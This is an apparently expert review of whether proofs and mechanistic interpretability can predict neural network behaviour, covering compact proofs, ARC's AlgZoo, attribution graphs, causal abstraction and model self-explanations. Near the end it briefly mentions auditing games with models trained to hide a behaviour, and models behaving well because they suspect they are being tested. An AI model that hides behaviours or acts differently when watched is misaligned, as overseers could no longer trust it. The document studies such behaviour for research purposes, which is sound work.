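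The region is also too small to contain any other text. Zhang and colleagues consider changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest prompt with a different token. Even a complete proof would therefore cover just one real prompt.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build regions that contain other texts. For each word, they take the points that represent its synonyms and include everything between them. The resulting region covers every combination of synonyms, which would be impossible to list for a long sentence. But current verifiers can't carry such a region through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff check individual layers instead.

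The property being verified may also be false over a larger region. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next token 21 per cent of the time. A better verifier would only find those counterexamples faster. They may not be failures, though, since a different next token may be just as good a continuation.

### Proofs as safety guarantees

Some researchers want proofs to play a central role in the safety of advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose systems with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that developers should have to provide such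 evidence above some level of risk, as the makers of other safety-critical systems already do.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification. "The label stays the same" is a precise property of a network's output, but whether an answer helps someone make a weapon depends on what the reader already knows and does next. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical models, and that our models of people and the physical world are far too incomplete to support strong guarantees.

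The set of inputs is itself hard to define for the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. To build each region, the designers generated rephrasings of a sentence, used a separate language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and found a counterexample in 662.

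Neither a proof nor a counterexample transfers directly to real conversations. The classifier may still make a mistake when a user's rephrasing falls outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input.

Supporters of guaranteed safety address part of this problem by proposing to verify something other than the network. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests that a powerful AI should write an ordinary program for a task, and that people should then verify and deploy that program. He compares this to asking an expert to write a rocket's software instead of steering the rocket. The network's behaviour then matters much less, because the proof applies to the program regardless of what wrote it.

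This is more promising than verifying a large network directly, but it works only for tasks that a program can do and whose requirements someone can state. Tegmark's example of current work is the messaging app Signal, where developers can check the code against a written protocol. No comparable protocol exists for giving medical advice, so the objection about specifications still applies to open-ended tasks like this, and would apply even if verifiers could handle the largest language models.

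## Does understanding a small network make it cheaper to predict?

A general-purpose verifier applies the same procedure to every network, whatever the network has learned. Knowing how a particular network works should make it easier to predict, as knowing the formula |x₁ − x₂| did for the two-neuron example. This suggests that we can test an explanation of a network by checking whether it reduces the work needed to predict the network accurately. Researchers have tried this on networks small enough to study completely.

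### Proofs that use the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy is 99.92 per cent. The researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on each transformer's accuracy over all possible sequences, using as little computation as possible.

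Gross and colleagues first worked out how one of the transformers finds the answer. In this kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers use a network's weights and activations to try to recover the algorithm it has learned. The attention head gives each number in the sequence a score and a weight proportional to e^score. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 17, 5, 20, 18, the number 20 gets about 90 per cent of the attention. The head copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the transformer's answer is 20. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output have little effect. The other 150 transformers work in the same way.

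The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the transformer on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention adds up a separate contribution from each number. Among the numbers other than the largest and the last, the proof finds the one that most favours a given wrong answer and replaces the rest with it. If the transformer gets all such simplified sequences right, it must get the original right too, so it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

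Even shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers. They group all the third numbers that are well below the largest, and assume that each does as much harm as the worst in the group could. They also bound some parts of the calculation separately, which can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes −10y and another 10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10.1. Moving the 10y into the first part before taking the minimums gives the correct limit. This kind of rearrangement doubled the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof could guarantee.

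The table gives averages over the 151 transformers, with FLOPs rounded to the nearest power of two. The last column estimates how many separate numbers someone would still need to describe a transformer's behaviour if the explanation behind the proof were correct. For brute force, this is 64 numbers per sequence, one for each possible answer.

| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
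|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic without the rearrangement | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention scores | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The sub-cubic proof takes a sixteenth of the cubic proof's computation, but its guarantee is another 25 points weaker. Simplifying the attention scores leaves less unexplained but saves no arithmetic in a network of this size.

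The simplification treats the 64 × 64 table of attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number receiving attention. This fits some of the transformers better than others, and where it fit better, the guarantee tended to be tighter without a longer proof. The tightness of a guarantee can therefore indicate how faithful an explanation is.

These FLOP counts leave out the human work of finding the mechanism and designing the proofs. Some of that work can be reused, since Gross and colleagues studied one transformer closely and then applied the same proofs to the rest. Sampling is much simpler if only an estimate of accuracy is needed. A thousand random sequences give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points, but they provide no guarantee.

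### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables, and a shorter proof would avoid multiplying them out. It can instead approximate each of the four by a simple pattern and bound how the errors combine. But the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made it too loose to guarantee any useful accuracy.

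The leftover errors look random, so they mostly cancel, but a proof must allow for them all being in the same direction. If 10,000 independent errors each add or subtract 1 at random, the size of their sum is typically about 100, but in the worst case it is 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors aren't all in the same direction.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this work but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that the unexplained parts of a network have no structure until someone finds some. People already estimate in this way that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, applied the idea to the same kind of transformer. His calculation roughly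 follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower limits, but they are not guarantees and could change if someone finds more structure.

### Modular addition and permutations

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP layers, which are usually harder to explain than attention. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with an MLP layer of 512 neurons. These networks add two numbers modulo 59, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 58.

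Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent a number a by the angle ka, for a few frequencies k. The MLP layer then doubles the angle k(a + b)/2 to k(a + b). The researchers had established the doubling by running the layer on every input, but had not explained how the layer does it.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own phase φ. Apart from a scaling factor, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) and adds it to the score of each possible answer c with weight cos(kc + 2φ). The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral from −π to π:

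∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The result is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve.

This explanation leads to a short proof. After setting aside a linear part that is easy to calculate, Yip and colleagues had a curve whose slope never exceeds 2, so the positions and widths of the rectangles limit the error for every a, b and c at once. The time to calculate this limit grows with the number of neurons, not the number of possible inputs. For the network they studied most closely, the limits were between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's typical size, while the actual errors were 3 to 5 per cent. The limits are this loose partly because they ignore how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. They also cover only this one step, so they don't prove that the network adds correctly.

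The account of the angles was also incomplete. It predicts that the scores shrink for certain pairs of inputs, but a formula without this shrinking explained 98 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with 86 per cent for a formula with it. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker frequencies in the same neurons, which compensate for the shrinking.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs are possible. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both had missed.

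Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the correct answer's score leads every other score in this network, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from these. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be correct. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee weaker but never false. The idealised network is so symmetrical that a single forward pass gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs.

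The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and for most of the others it guaranteed nothing. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks didn't fit their explanation. Among the 55 networks that did fit, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

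A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. That doesn't show the explanation was false, because a poor translation into a proof would have the same result. But a more common test, in which researchers change parts of a network and observe the effect, had failed to expose the gaps. The test gave similar results even on a network for which the explanation could not be true.

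### Generating the proofs automatically

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism, with a tighter bound indicating accuracy and a cheaper proof indicating simplicity. Until recently, however, someone had to design a proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive one from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers at once as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof follows the crosscoder's error from layer to layer:

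error after a layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error from the layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. As in interval bound propagation, the limit on the error can grow rapidly with depth even if the actual error hardly grows.

The experiments used a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of the total feature strength at a neuron. A training penalty raised this share to 60 per cent and barely reduced the accuracy of the crosscoder's description of the activations.

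The researchers then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. A penalised crosscoder retained 63 per cent of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty therefore makes single layers much easier to approximate, but the bound for the whole model is still too loose to be useful.

### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center's AlgZoo contains even smaller networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights. The task is to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without having to guarantee the result.

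ARC's most-studied networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list of independent draws from a standard Gaussian. They are recurrent, which means they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. If h holds the neurons' current activations and x is the next number, each step replaces h with ReLU(Wh + wx), where W and w contain the weights. After the last step, the network gives each position a score and chooses the one with the highest score.

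The simplest network in ARC's case study has two neurons, p and q, and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. The analysis led ARC to a version with hand-picked weights that is always right:

after x₁: p = ReLU(x₁), q = ReLU(−x₁)

after x₂: p = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The second step works because p − q equals x₁ after the first step. It produces the same values as the two hidden neurons in the network for |x₁ − x₂|. The first position's score is now p − q = x₂ − x₁, and the second position's score is x₁ − x₂, so the network picks the first position exactly when x₁ is smaller.

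The trained network's weights are similar but not exact. The second position's score minus the first's is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, where a₁ and a₂ are positive and their values depend on which part of the input plane the input is in. There are six such parts, called linear pieces, and each is a wedge with its tip at the origin.

In four of the wedges, comparing a₁ with a₂ is enough to prove that the network is always right. The other two contain the line x₁ = x₂, where the network should change its answer. It would do so at exactly the right place if a₁ and a₂ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. This tilts the boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the network is wrong in a thin sliver on each side of the origin. Together the slivers cover an angle of 1/2,048. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so

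error rate ≈ (1/2,048)/(2π) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate, and the calculation takes only a few operations. Sampling would take about 1.3 million runs to measure the rate to within ten per cent.

### Surprise accounting

A correct estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is complete. To judge this, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures how much of a network's behaviour still looks like a coincidence:

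total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of surprise. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second counts those it doesn't explain.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that returns "true" for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each result is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit of explanation. Since an OR gate returns "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, the results now contribute 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the last gate always receives one "true". Checking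 this takes 23 observations about the gates, each worth one bit, and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 23 bits.

For the network with ten weights, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the weights and for whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1. Comparing the two coefficients in four wedges adds 4 bits, and finding that they agree to one part in 2,048 in the other two wedges adds 22. The error rate follows almost exactly from these facts, so the total is about 40 bits.

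ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. Nobody has measured that number for this network, but ARC finds 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to reach such a low error rate.

### Why checking every piece fails in deeper networks

The next network ARC studied has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even for a network this small, checking each linear piece separately would be too laborious to count as a good explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar pieces together, and its estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, and it built a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

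The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. One example uses a layer that computes 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the layer folds the interval in half and stretches it to its original length. A second such layer folds it again, giving four pieces, and 30 layers give more than a billion pieces with only 60 neurons. In a recurrent network each step acts as another layer, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the list, even though the number of neurons stays the same.

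Checking so many pieces takes far more computation than sampling. It also fails as an explanation, because each check adds to the surprise. At 32 bits each, 432 weights take up 13,824 bits, so an explanation that made more than 13,824 one-bit checks would be longer than a list of the weights.

### The network with 432 weights

The AlgZoo network from the first section, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy, has 16 neurons and 432 weights. ARC found five neurons with a recognisable role. Neuron 2 holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none was positive. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, so the two add up to the largest number so far.

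Neurons 1, 6 and 7 subtract the latest number from a maximum. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, while neurons 1 and 6 each leave out one earlier number. After 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, for example, neuron 7 holds 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, while neuron 6 leaves out the 1.2 and holds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum, so such maximums help to find the second-largest number. ARC used them to build by hand a network that is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it.

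ARC could not turn this account into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections. The descriptions of the five are only approximate, and the accuracy may depend on small deviations from them. In the ten-weight network, the entire error rate came from a mismatch of one part in 2,048. It is correct to say that this network compares two numbers, but that description alone is not enough to calculate how often it fails.

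ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the larger network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. One run takes about 5,800 FLOPs, so a thousand runs take less than six million FLOPs and estimate the accuracy with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered versions of the network. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

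Several readers attempted the challenge in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. One found that the activations follow a spiral as the network processes the list, and that the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. The same reader worked out which neurons are active at each step when the list has only two non-zero numbers, which reduces the network to a series of linear calculations.

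This account is much fuller than ARC's account of five neurons, but it leaves out the cases that determine the accuracy. When the reader set every number except the two largest to zero, the network was always right. Its errors on ordinary lists therefore depend on the other eight numbers, whose effects the simplified calculation omits. Another participant asked whether the account could be used to estimate the accuracy, and pointed out that this would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. By April 2026, nobody in the discussion had posted an estimate that matched the accuracy measured by sampling.

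## Do explanations of large language models predict what they will do?

Nobody can explain a language model with billions of weights as fully as researchers have explained the smallest networks. A partial explanation may still help people predict what the model will do, and the direct way to test this is to give someone the explanation and ask them to predict an output they haven't seen. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this test. In forward simulation, the person predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of the input.

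### Descriptions of neurons and features

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied forward simulation to single neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure, GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron was especially active and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Then GPT-4 used only this description to estimate the neuron's activation at every token of new text. The description's score is the correlation between the estimated and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

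More than 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most descriptions scored far lower. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which a short description can't capture. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. Descriptions of these features generally score better than descriptions of neurons.

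A simulator can score highly and still make large mistakes. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator estimates 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the simulator missed the weaker activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons are hardest to interpret at their weaker activations. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features when they tested only the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when they sampled from the whole range.

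The score also depends on the simulator. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that a good score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices about how to run the procedure are the main source of variation in scores.

Even a perfect description of a neuron predicts only the neuron's activation, not the model's answer. Bills and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring the effect on the model's output. This procedure doesn't save computation, because estimating one neuron's activations with GPT-4 takes far more arithmetic than running all of GPT-2 XL.

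### Replacement models

An explanation in terms of features predicts the model's output only if it also describes how the features interact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a replacement model at Anthropic for this purpose. It keeps the original's attention layers but replaces its MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of features trained to reproduce their outputs. If x is the stream of numbers that enters layer ℓ, the features' activations a and the estimated MLP output ŷ are

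a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where E and D are tables of trained weights, and JumpReLU outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Each feature can thus contribute to its own layer and every later one. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, with a penalty for having many features active.

The largest version for an 18-layer model had ten million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. These were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original gave the right token less than 80 per cent probability. The draft models used in speculative decoding usually do better on ordinary text, but they don't provide a readable explanation. The replacement probably also takes more arithmetic than the layers it replaces, because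 it has millions of features to compute.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives the figure of about 50 per cent. Some later replacements agree much more often. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but on a small set of prompts about one kind of task, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

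Errors in the early layers change the inputs to later ones and can add up until the output is wrong. To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise its activations, and hold these fixed. They also add the transcoder's error back at every layer. If an MLP output is 5.0 and the features account for 4.6, an error term supplies the other 0.4. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

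This agreement is no evidence that the explanation is right. A transcoder whose features always output zero would also match perfectly, because the error terms would contain the entire MLP output. We know the correction of 0.4 only after running the original model on that prompt, and it will be different for the next prompt. The local model can therefore be used to explain an answer only after the original model has produced it, which is too late to predict it.

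The features can still provide most of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and error terms and the arrows show how strongly one node affects another. For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph shows features for the last three words leading to features that promote their initials, and then to the output "DAG". One measure of such a graph, the replacement score, is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the next token is matched 80 per cent of the time.

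Attribution graphs can be used to predict the effects of interventions on the same prompt. If the graph shows that one feature strongly affects another, switching off the first should change the second in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer.

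Some answers depend on parts of the computation that the graph leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked this choice to features that respond to the letter B after it appears in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

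A replacement that reconstructs MLP outputs more accurately doesn't necessarily predict the model's behaviour better. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacements from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones in each layer and training a linear correction to their combined output. These replacements reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but their token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore has little effect on the model's behaviour.

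Much of an explanation also changes if someone trains the transcoder again. Of a million transcoder features for one layer of a Gemma model, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second transcoder trained from different random weights. About half of these corresponded to single neurons in the Gemma model. Two researchers could therefore explain the same answer with largely different features, although the shared features are active more often than the rest.

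### Causal abstraction

Another kind of explanation is an algorithm that the model supposedly carries out, such as "compare the first pair, compare the second pair, then check whether the two results agree". On ordinary inputs, the algorithm often predicts little more than that the model will answer correctly, which anyone who knows the task could guess. Causal abstraction is a harder test, in which the algorithm is used to predict what happens when a researcher copies an intermediate result from one run of the model into another.

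For the pairs (A, A) and (B, C), the first comparison gives "same" and the second gives "different", so the algorithm's answer is "no". For (D, E) and (F, F), the results are reversed, and the answer is again "no". If the algorithm is run on the first input, but the result of its first comparison is replaced with the one from the second input, both comparisons agree on "different" and the answer becomes "yes".

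A researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network, using the activations thought to hold the first comparison. If the network also changes its answer to "yes", this supports the explanation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines interchange-intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

It is hard to know which activations to swap because a network may spread one intermediate result over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function φ that converts the activations h into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert back with φ⁻¹. The map is usually a linear one that rotates the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear.

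Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative without such a restriction. If φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The main conditions are that, in every layer, different inputs produce different activations and some setting of the activations can produce each possible output. Because the activations then identify the input, φ can be chosen so that each swap, once converted back into activations, happens to produce the answer the algorithm requires.

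The theorem only shows that such a map exists, and finding it could require memorising every input. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on new examples. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, where the right answer is the recipient's name. Sufficiently flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even on language models with random weights. These untrained models couldn't do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the map. Linear maps came close to 100 per cent only on the fully trained model.

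That result is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but it's less clear that models store everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a large pretrained language model storing an intermediate result non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) showed that even linear maps can link unrelated features into something that behaves like the hypothesised variable. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A high score is therefore convincing only if the same method gives low scores for untrained networks and for algorithms known to be wrong.

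### Explanations in words

A model's explanation of its own answer is much easier to obtain than an attribution graph. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026) tested whether such explanations help a reader predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. These five always saw the first model's original answer, and made each prediction both with and without its explanation.

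*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which runs a similar test with human readers as well, notes that an explanation can add little when readers already predict well without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it removes ten of the 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 33 per cent. The explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 36.5 per cent. Very small models gave the worst explanations of their own behaviour, but among the leading commercial models there was no clear trend with size.

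Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, so that staying on course would kill the women, it swerved.

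A model's own explanation also helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, a possibility that Binder's experiments also raised.

These datasets describe each case with a short list of attributes, so an explanation only has to convey which ones mattered. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied less tidy behaviour, taken mostly from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". It described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30.

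The task was to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Another language model made the predictions. It read the original conversation and could also use one of three tools that describe Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder writes a description of them, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features with a label for each. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 predictions, where 0.5 is chance.

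| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder to find out why. Its output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt being edited, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only three of the 479 cases where the edit had an effect. It also made Claude more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect, and fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had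 one.

The tools had access only to activations from the original conversation. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene on the model, because using them would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. Methods that use the weights might do better, but the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running the model.

Training helped more than tools did. After Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on tens of thousands of results from such edits, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude did from the conversation alone. But in a separate comparison, a Llama model trained on the same data about the smaller Qwen model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the Qwen model itself did, and the Qwen model likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour. These results therefore don't support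 the idea that models have privileged self-knowledge. They don't refute Mayne and colleagues either, because writing an explanation is a different task from answering yes or no about an edit.

After the models were trained to write full explanations, their explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

In all these experiments, the reader is a large language model, so a prediction may well take as much computation as running the original on the altered prompt, and it would be less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the predictions have no practical use in themselves. They justify the test as a proxy for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Researchers have less reason to trust a tool's answers to those questions if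 it fails on predictions they can check.

### Is prediction the right test?

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The Alignment Research Center goes further and treats an explanation of a trained model as an estimate of the model's average performance, deduced from its structure. Researchers can use either standard to show that an explanation has failed, even if it sounds plausible.

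Good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation, though. The assessors described earlier forecast a model's successes from records of its past answers, without explaining how it works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares such forecasts to those of an oracle, which we can trust only because of its track record. The paper distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

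For the network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, the explanation "subtract the smaller input from the larger" is behaviourally faithful because it always gives the right output. But the network has no separate step for finding which input is larger. It adds two ReLUs, and an explanation must include those steps to be explanatorily faithful. Such an explanation is more useful for predicting what will change if someone alters a weight or removes a neuron.

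Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations precise enough to run as a program, which requires more than prediction alone. This standard is harder to apply to a language model, because someone has to decide which activations correspond to which step of the program. If any mapping between activations and steps is allowed, then by Sutter and colleagues' theorem almost any explanation can be made to match the model.

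Other researchers care less about prediction than about whether an explanation helps to find or fix a fault. Tools like those Karvonen and colleagues tested do better by this standard. They have clearly helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide a behaviour and an investigator has to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because the training leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt and therefore stand out. The cause of naturally occurring behaviour, however, is usually something in the prompt itself.

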